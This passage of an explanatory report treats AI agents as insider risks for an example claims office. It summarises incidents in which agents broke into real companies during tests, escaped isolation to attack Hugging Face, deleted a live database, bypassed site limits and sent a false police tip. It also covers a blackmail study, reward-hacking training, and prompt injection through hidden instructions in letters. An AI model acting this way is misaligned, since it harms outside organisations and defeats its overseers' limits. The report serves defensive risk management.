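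Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until some models failed. They therefore warn against ranking models by these rates or treating the rates as typical of real work. The samples are also small, so under the 3/*n* rule, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail up to about 15 percent of the time in the same scenario.

### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

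In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its tests had harmed real organisations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

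Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. There were three victims:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
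- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' written reasoning had described the real systems as part of a simulation. In a September reassessment, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on the models' own statements. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points during the incident, after adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents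 partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The research model's good behaviour also turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5 percent of runs. In July, Anthropic had mentioned this model's restraint as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models.

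Two of the four causes apply here. A misconfiguration opened the connection, and the model then used it because it pursued its goal beyond any limit its owner would have approved. Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal other than completing the exercise. An analyst can estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that a route is open by the chance that the agent takes an open route, so lowering either chance reduces the risk.

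In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of the incidents. Anthropic says this is because it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and it has now added one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* claims that no pre-release test can detect an agentic insider threat, but Anthropic's explanation suggests that these incidents are weak evidence for that claim.

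In that new simulated test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the environment as fake. Recognising a test seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail, but it may make models more willing to attack systems that they treat as imaginary. Because it can bias the results in either direction, an analyst can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

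In a related test that comes closer to office work, Anthropic gave models software, data and maintenance tasks that they couldn't finish without leaving the permitted environment. The share of runs in which a model tried to leave ranged from 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Mythos 5.1.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs in August 2026. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of them. The model was again Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards. An unintended goal fits best as the cause, since the model went beyond what AISI had allowed.

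In September, AISI reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulation runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Anthropic's latest models did better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, but Mythos 5 did worse than the models before it. The claims office therefore can't assume that an update will make its agent either safer or more dangerous.

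### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

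This also looks like an unintended goal, and an Anthropic experiment suggests where such a goal might come from. The company tested eight of its released models in a simplified copy of the incident, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 attacked in 38 percent of runs after researchers deliberately trained it on flawed exercises, where a model could get a high score without doing the task properly. The experiment can't establish what happened in OpenAI's training, but it shows that training alone can lead a model to attack.

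*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) treats the break-in as insider risk. That is correct only from OpenAI's perspective, since the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face.

### Agents at ordinary work

All these agents were being tested. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from the company Replit to build an application. He reported that it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive apologised. The agent had real access to the database, and nobody had set out to provoke it. One event isn't enough to tell whether the agent made a simple error or worked around an instruction that was in the way of its task.

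Anthropic has since disclosed milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a restriction on data
- using link-shortening services to avoid a limit on one of the model's tools

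Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company says that the cases it has found had minimal effects.

At least one case came from everyday work. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an Anthropic employee was using Mythos 5 when it bypassed a limit and obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee, although no one had asked it to attack anything.

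In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, this was an error that incomplete instructions made possible. The police system marked the tip as spam.

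### Insiders to whom

Each agent had legitimate access to something, but often not to the system it harmed.

| Case | Likeliest cause | Insider to | Outsider to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail study (simulated) | Unintended goal | The fictional company | Nobody |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Misconfiguration, then an unintended goal | The test environment | The organisations attacked |
| AISI's 122 runs | Unintended goal | AISI's test environment | Systems outside the task |
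| AISI's simulation | Unintended goal | The simulated test environment | The simulated targets |
| OpenAI's agents | Unintended goal | OpenAI's test environment | Hugging Face |
| Replit | Error or unintended goal | Lemkin's project | Nobody |
| State agency's data | Unintended goal | The employee's session | The state agency |
| Police tip | Error | Anthropic's test environment | The police |

The cause can also depend on which resource is considered. For Anthropic, the Mythos 5 incident began with a misconfiguration, but for the security company involved, the cause was that the model stole and used its credentials.

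Like any organisation that runs agents, the claims office should treat its agent as an insider to the claim files and as a possible intruder on every outside system it can contact, such as a garage's website. The office can record those systems as part of the agent's reach.

### Why ten runs in 122 is not a yearly rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 5 to 14 percent. The office would expect unsanctioned actions in 164 of the claims agent's 2,000 tasks a year if it treated each task as a run, but only in about one year in twelve if it treated each year as a run. These estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, and AISI's result gives no reason to prefer either.

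AISI also chose tasks that would reveal dangerous behaviour. A model asked to carry out a cyberattack starts much closer to harm than one asked to list overdue claims. For this reason, Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use. The runs can also be much longer than office tasks. Those behind Anthropic's break-ins each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The missing safeguards probably raise the rate further. Anthropic later checked its records of the first three incidents and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all of them. An office that uses a public product has some of that protection, though a filter designed to stop hacking may not stop an agent from sending a claim file to the wrong person.

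Repeated runs make the sample look larger than it is. If a tester runs ten exercises twelve times each, the 120 results cover only ten situations, and one badly designed exercise could account for most of the failures. The count of agents at Hugging Face has the same problem. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58 percent) were attackers, but they exchanged messages during a single event, so an analyst could equally well record one incident in one test.

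These problems all tend to make test results overstate the rate in a real office, or state it too precisely. Unreported incidents make the rate look too low. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered until August. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic found it on 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, American officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties, but a company can't do this for an incident that nobody has found.

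The main obstacle is the lack of a count of ordinary use, and Anthropic's figures show how much a rate depends on what is counted. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A wider search, reported in September, covered roughly 481 million records, including many unrelated to cyberattacks, and the total was seven harmful runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the two counts describe almost the same events. Neither rate measures office work, because the first covers only tests in which the model might have reached the internet, and the second mixes tests, training exercises and partial logs.

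Replit's agent deleted one database, but its failure rate can't be calculated because the number of times it had worked on a live database without damage is not public.

### What to count instead

A usable denominator counts the occasions on which a particular kind of harm could have happened. It therefore differs for each cause:

| Cause | Count these events | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Thefts | Credentials in use, multiplied by the years each was in use |
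| Manipulation through input | Hostile messages that worked | Hostile messages the agent read |
| Error or misconfiguration | Serious mistakes | Tasks the agent carried out |
| Unintended goal | Limits the agent got round | Limits the agent ran into |

The last row is the most relevant to the tests. Suppose an agent does *N* tasks a year, runs into a limit in a share *m* of them, and gets round a share *c* of those limits. It would then be expected to get round *N* × *m* × *c* limits a year. Tests such as AISI's and Anthropic's give a rough idea of *c* in difficult situations, usually without safeguards. They give no information about *m*, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its test arise in real use.

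The claims office could measure *m* itself. If its agent runs into a limit in 1 task in 50, such as a medical file it may not open, that makes 40 limits a year. If the agent gets round 1 percent of them, the office can expect an average of 0.4 workarounds a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. Most workarounds would be minor, like the link shorteners. To derive a figure comparable to the analyst's 0.005, the office would also need to know what share of workarounds ends with the agent copying all the files.

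After a year in which the agent respected all 40 limits, one office could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that *c* is below about 7.5 percent, which is hardly better than AISI's figure for a model without safeguards. Showing that *c* is below 1 percent would take 300 respected limits, or seven and a half years, and the supplier will have replaced the model long before then.

The supplier is better placed to do it. If it has 1,000 customers like the claims office, it could collect 40,000 such cases in a year. For each model version, it would have to record how many limits the agents ran into, how many they got round, which safeguards were on and what access the agents had. It would also have to report how it searched for violations, because a search that finds only half of them would halve the measured rate. Even 40,000 cases without a violation would not rule out a dormant trigger.

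## Choosing controls and checking that they work

The claims office can't wait seven and a half years for a reliable failure rate, so it has to choose controls while the likelihood of harm is still uncertain. Limiting the agent to the clerk's 400 files is an easy choice because it is worthwhile under almost any estimate of that likelihood. Most other controls on insiders come from personnel security, which developed them for people. Martin and Mercer sort these controls into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken while it trusts that person, and foundations such as governance and workplace culture.

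They find that no ordinary pre-employment check applies directly to an AI system, though several have useful analogies. They don't discuss API keys or service accounts, but the same exercise works for those too:

| Measure for an employee | API key | Service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Check who issued it and who has had a copy | Check the program's supplier and code | Check the model's origin and test the agent |
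| Monitoring | Watch where requests come from and how many there are | Compare activity with the schedule | Compare actions with the task |
| Deterrence | Only affects people who might misuse it | Only affects people who might misuse it | Depends on the model and the wording |
| Help for staff in difficulty | No equivalent | No equivalent | A way to stop and ask a person |
| Departure | Cancel it at the service that issued it | Disable the account and end its sessions | Revoke every credential and stop everything the agent started |

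### Vetting something that changes

Martin and Mercer suggest starting the vetting of an AI agent with its model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and test results, which they compare to a CV. Where the model was built is a little like an applicant's nationality, and its training data is like the people an applicant has associated with. Models have no criminal records, but Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as AISI could keep them.

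A model card usually comes from someone who wants the model to be chosen, which is also the main weakness of a CV. The office should therefore run its own tests with invented files. Martin and Mercer judge a person's trustworthiness by good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, and think all but the first apply reasonably well to AI. A tester can count errors to measure competence, repeat a task to measure consistency, and test integrity by blocking a task to see whether the agent respects the limit.

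An employer can rely on vetting for some time because the same person comes to work every day, but an AI agent can keep its name and account while its supplier replaces the underlying model. The office should therefore approve a specific combination of model version, standing instructions and tools, and test the agent as if it were new whenever any of these changes. Its contract should require the supplier to announce changes so that the office knows when to repeat the tests.

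Vetting can still miss an agent that misbehaves only in situations the tests left out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares such an agent to an employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals but passes every audit and does valuable work. The survey describes these employees as more dangerous than people coerced by an outsider. The office therefore also needs controls that work after deployment.

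### Monitoring without human signs

Managers can notice when an employee starts working odd hours or complaining about her boss. Those signs don't help with a backup account that runs at 2 a.m. every night, but its regular schedule would make even one deletion at noon stand out. Unusual activity by an AI agent is harder to recognise because its work varies with each request.

In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Paul Reid of the security company AttackIQ recommends first establishing which tools and data agents normally use. His colleague Jon Baker warns that an attacker working through an agent may look much like the organisation's own agent trying to exceed its limits, and suggests looking at what happened before and after the attempted access.

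Phil Venables's model of how insider-risk programmes mature has five stages, and this comparison with normal behaviour is the third. Aviv Nahum writes in SC Media that most programmes get stuck there because unusual behaviour isn't necessarily risky. At the fourth stage, the system investigates the behaviour and produces a verdict with evidence.

Some invented figures show why the investigation matters. The claims agent does 2,000 tasks a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every 20,000. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of serious mistakes but also flags 2 percent of harmless tasks. It would produce about 40 false alerts a year and 0.09 real ones, so roughly one alert in 450 would be real. One person can check 40 alerts a year, but 50 such agents would generate about 2,000, and people who have seen hundreds of false alerts tend to stop reading them carefully.

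Machines can leave fuller records than people do, since software can store every prompt, tool call and result. But in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that these records may be incomplete because tools may act outside the part of the system an organisation monitors. The logs can also be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find anything in them. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs.

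Logging everything an agent does also records information about people. The claims agent's log would contain claimants' medical details and everything the clerk typed. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which proposes a way to trace harm through groups of agents, warns that others could later use such records for new purposes. It recommends conducting a formal privacy assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and deleting raw records once the system has stored a verifiable digest of them. The office should decide in advance who may read the log and whether managers may use it to judge the clerk's work.

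Colleagues can give useful warnings about AI agents, as they can about human insiders. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which describes a survey by the access-control vendor Delinea, says some employees saw an AI tool reach more information than they expected and never reported it. Seventy-six percent had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Employees who have broken a rule may be reluctant to report what the tool did next, so workplace culture matters for detecting machine insiders too.

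### Threatening an agent, or giving it a way out

The risk of losing her job may deter an employee from selling customers' details. An API key can't be deterred, but the prospect of getting caught may deter someone from stealing it. Martin and Mercer apply the same idea to AI, and would try to convince outsiders that the organisation will stop and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider.

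Researchers can test whether a penalty affects the agent itself. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants for a company. The models' instructions included an environmental regulation on large purchases, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models. Some models treated the regulation as binding whatever its wording, while others tended to break it when the penalty was low or it wasn't phrased as a command.

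Stating a penalty sometimes encouraged violations, because it turned a legal duty into a comparison of costs. If the fine is $10,000 and the certified supplier charges $50,000 more, breaking the rule looks like a saving. The compliance rates come from one simulated job, so they can't be used to predict how often the claims office's own agent will break a rule. But the office still has good reason to write "Do not open medical files" without naming a penalty, and to repeat its tests if anyone rewords the rule. Removing the agent's permission to open those files is better, because it works however the model responds to wording.

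Good managers help employees before a problem gets worse. An organisation can give an agent similar help with a tool that pauses any task it can't finish within its limits and sends the problem to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer by default. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that organisations should either block an agent's out-of-scope action or ask for a decision on it.

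To test whether this helps, the office can give its agent 100 varied tasks that run into a limit, first without the tool and then with it. If the agent gets round the limit in ten tasks without the tool and in two with it, the tool is probably worth the time it takes to answer requests. The benefit will not last if requests go unanswered all weekend, because the clerk will then look for a way round the limit.

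### When a machine leaves

Administrators know when to remove an employee's access because the departure has a date. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's revised guide for employers has new advice on departures that go badly. Machine identities, however, have no end date unless somebody sets one. In Delinea's survey, 42 percent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

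An API key is the easiest identity to revoke. If the office cancels the claims system's key for the vendor, every copy stops working at once. Deleting the file that contained the key would leave any other copies usable. Before revoking a service account's access, the administrator also has to find out which programs depend on it, because cutting off the thief may also make the monthly report fail.

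An agent may have several credentials, an open session, scheduled tasks and sub-agents that it started. It may also have created new keys or a spare account, as the intruder at Cloudflare did, and could leave these behind without planning to use them.

The agent's session may continue after an administrator has disabled its account. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without querying the issuing server to confirm that the token is still valid. If the token has an hour left, an agent opening 150 files a minute could open another 9,000. The office can shorten the tokens' lifetime or make the claims system check every request with the issuing server. The second option is slower and stops all work if that server fails.

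Revoking access also can't recover information already copied from the files. The agent's stored memory may contain summaries of claims, and the supplier may have used claim files to train a model. The office has to delete its own copies separately and depends on the supplier to deal with the rest.

### Two approvers with one model

An organisation that requires two people to approve a payment relies on them to make different mistakes. Suppose each approver overlooks 10 percent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If the second approver overlooks 60 percent of the requests that the first one missed, 6 percent get through. If both always make the same mistakes, 10 percent get through, because the second approver catches nothing the first one missed.

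Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from one developer or share a base architecture. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models, so buying better models may not make their errors more independent.

Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check each other. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives this some support. Researchers planted errors in code and documents and compared ways of reviewing them. Two reviews by the same model in separate sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 56.7 percent, which still left more than four errors in ten undetected. The experiment used only three reviewer models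 from two developers, so the second model may have helped because it was more capable, not because it was different.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the errors of the two kinds were correlated too. Changing supplier therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. It is less clear how much the office would lose by replacing a human approver. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier test of same-model review in a fresh session, had no human reviewers for comparison.

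All these experiments are about finding mistakes, but an approver may also face deliberate manipulation. A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter could redirect the agent that proposes a payment and then the agent that approves it. The office can make this harder by showing the approving agent only the proposed payment and the claim record, not the letter. For a large payment, one of the two approvers should be a person who has time to read the file.

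### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian guidance is a joint publication of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA, one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

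| Category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. |
| Design and configuration | A customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who controls one of its components uses the old decisions to reach customers' accounts. |
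| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. |
| Structural | Several agents pass unclear tasks to each other and accept each other's false results. One then picks a malicious tool, which spreads bad instructions and exposes sensitive data. |
| Accountability | Several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and scattered logs hide which of them caused the error. |

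The categories overlap, and excessive access contributes to the harm in each of the first three scenarios, so much of the agencies' advice concerns identity and privilege. They recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, which rules out the claims agent's current use of the clerk's session. They also advise organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that are not listed.

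The agencies also want systems to check permission at every request, and to issue credentials for powerful actions only when an agent needs them. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another, the delegation should expire, and there should be a record of who granted what. These rules would make it easier to limit an agent to actions that the user's rights, the agent's ceiling and the task's scope all allow, because all three would be up to date when the agent acts.

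The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval by several agents is a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model, which the guidance doesn't discuss.

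Reversibility matters even for small tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities issued a reminder about the guidance in August, after an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

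The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Claim files contain personal and medical information, so the claims office would have to change its agent to follow this advice. It could give the agent only a table of claim numbers and dates, which is enough to list overdue claims. Many offices will want an agent to do more than that. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

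### Where the stakes are already high

Pistillo and colleagues, by contrast, write about models already deployed on classified networks. They recommend testing the models adversarially in conditions like those they are used in, monitoring them continuously so that someone can block harmful actions promptly, and strengthening controls over time so that a model that evades both the tests and the monitoring still can't do harm.

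All three recommendations have counterparts in the Five Eyes guidance. Pistillo and colleagues add the idea of a security clearance for models, based on the common standards and continuous vetting that the US government applies to people with access to classified information. An agency would list the disqualifying behaviour in advance and have procedures for containing a model, revoking its authority and formally reviewing the case.

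Defining disqualifying behaviours is useful because the organisation has to decide what it will tolerate before it depends on the agent. If the claims agent gets the contents of a medical file through the letter service, the office can suspend it under a rule that everyone already knows. Without such a rule, the manager has to weigh the breach against a backlog of claims. But the memorandum doesn't specify which behaviours should disqualify an agent. If getting the contents of one medical file is enough, the office may lose its agent every few months, and staff may stop reporting breaches.

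The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage AI agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, whereas Pistillo and colleagues want insider-risk programmes to cover them. Neither of their documents reports a measurement of how much its recommended controls reduce harm.

### One programme or two

The best argument for a single programme is that investigators often don't know at first whether a person or a machine caused an incident. If 20,000 claim files are copied through the agent's account, the cause might be a thief, a hidden instruction, a dishonest clerk or the agent itself. Two programmes could each investigate half of the incident and close the file, assuming the case was the other's responsibility. Martin and Mercer think a combined field would need a new name and suggest "insider security".

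The case for two programmes rests on differences in law, speed and skill. An employee has legal rights when she is suspended or dismissed, in addition to the privacy limits on monitoring, and the office needs people who understand them, whereas an agent can be suspended without a hearing. An interview with the clerk can wait until Monday, but an agent that opens 150 files a minute needs immediate attention. Someone who can tell whether a token is still valid is also unlikely to be the right person to interview the clerk.

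Existing insider threat programmes are often designed around people. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes CISA's January 2026 guidance, which combines physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness but is about human insiders. SecureWorld concludes that the security executives it interviewed see managing human insiders and controlling autonomous systems that act with delegated privileges as two problems that only partly overlap.

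A single programme with two response teams seems the best arrangement. Every report would go to one place and open one case, led by one person. The technical team could suspend any machine identity immediately, without first proving who was at fault. Human resources and legal staff would join when the evidence pointed to an employee, and they would control what investigators could read about that employee. A small office may have only one person for all of this, but it can still decide whether to stop an agent separately from whether to accuse a colleague.

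### Who answers for an agent's act

Martin and Mercer think it is unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable for its actions, and they see no agreement on who should be accountable instead. The legal question may take years to settle, but managers can decide much of who is accountable within their own organisation. The Five Eyes agencies advise them to assign responsibility for errors clearly and name the owner of the risk in their policies.

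People and organizations should answer for what they control. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to get a repair estimate, and it sends 2,000 claim files to a garage. The clerk answers for what she asked. The administrator answers for any difference between the permissions the claims manager approved and those the system enforced. The supplier answers, under its contract, for the model and any instructions it changed. The claims manager answers for the decision to give an agent that much access and keep it running. The office normally answers to the claimants for all of it.

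The office's inventory lists the clerk as the person responsible for the agent, but she can't change its permissions or refuse an update. The claims manager can do both, so the inventory should name him instead. Holding the clerk responsible would give the office someone to blame but wouldn't make another incident less likely.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* proposes dividing blame for an outcome among agents according to how much each contributed. This could help engineers find the part that needs repair. But an agent can't compensate a claimant or explain itself to a regulator, so a person still needs to be accountable for each agent in the chain.

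### Four checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should test the controls, because a written policy is weak evidence that they work. In Delinea's survey, 99.7 percent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had a formal policy on which data AI tools could access. Only 57 percent said the policies were documented and enforced well enough that they understood what data the tools were allowed to use.

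The reviewer can begin by testing how long it takes to revoke one identity. In the claims office, this could be the agent's new account, tested on a quiet afternoon with the claims manager's consent. A small program tries to open a harmless test file every ten seconds with each of the agent's credentials. The reviewer reports a pretend theft and measures the time from the report to the last successful attempt, which may come well after the administrator says the account is closed. The check fails if any credential, copy or open session still works after the office's time limit. It also fails if nobody knows who is allowed to revoke the account, or if an unrelated program stops because it was using the same account without anyone's knowledge. At least one test should take place at night or at a weekend.

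Next, the reviewer picks several actions at random from the log and traces each to a responsible person. If the log shows that the agent opened file 812 last Tuesday, the office should be able to identify the person who asked for the work, the person who authorised the access, and the version of the agent's instructions at the time. Only 36 percent of IT respondents in Delinea's survey said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. A trace fails if it ends at a shared account, a team mailbox or someone who has left. It also fails if the log attributes the agent's action to the clerk, or if the named person has never heard of the agent. Even if ten traces succeed, about a quarter of all actions could still be untraceable.

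The third check is to remove one unused right. The backup account's right to delete claim files is a good candidate, though the account must still be able to delete its temporary files. An administrator removes the right, and the reviewer uses the account to try to delete an invented claim. If the deletion succeeds, the account has the same right by another route, perhaps through a group that nobody listed. The reviewer then waits for a full cycle of work, including the end of the month, and tries again. If the right has come back, an automatic process is probably restoring the old settings. If another program breaks, the right was in use and the inventory was wrong about its purpose. The administrator should be ready to restore the right quickly, since a failed backup could do more harm than leaving the right in place.

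For the last check, the reviewer replays an ordinary task, such as summarising a claimant's letter, in a test system. The letter contains a hidden instruction to send the claim file to another address. The test system contains invented files and has no connection to the outside world. Someone must verify that it is isolated, because Anthropic has had tests reach real companies. The clearest failure is that the file arrives in the test mailbox at that address. If the agent tries to send the file and the system blocks it, the permissions have worked, but the agent has followed a stranger's instruction and any route that remains open is still at risk. The check also fails if the block works but nobody receives an alert. One harmless result proves little, because an attacker can reword the letter. If the agent ignores the instructions in 60 varied letters, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident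 that letters of that kind succeed less than about 5 percent of the time. That estimate applies only until the supplier changes the model.
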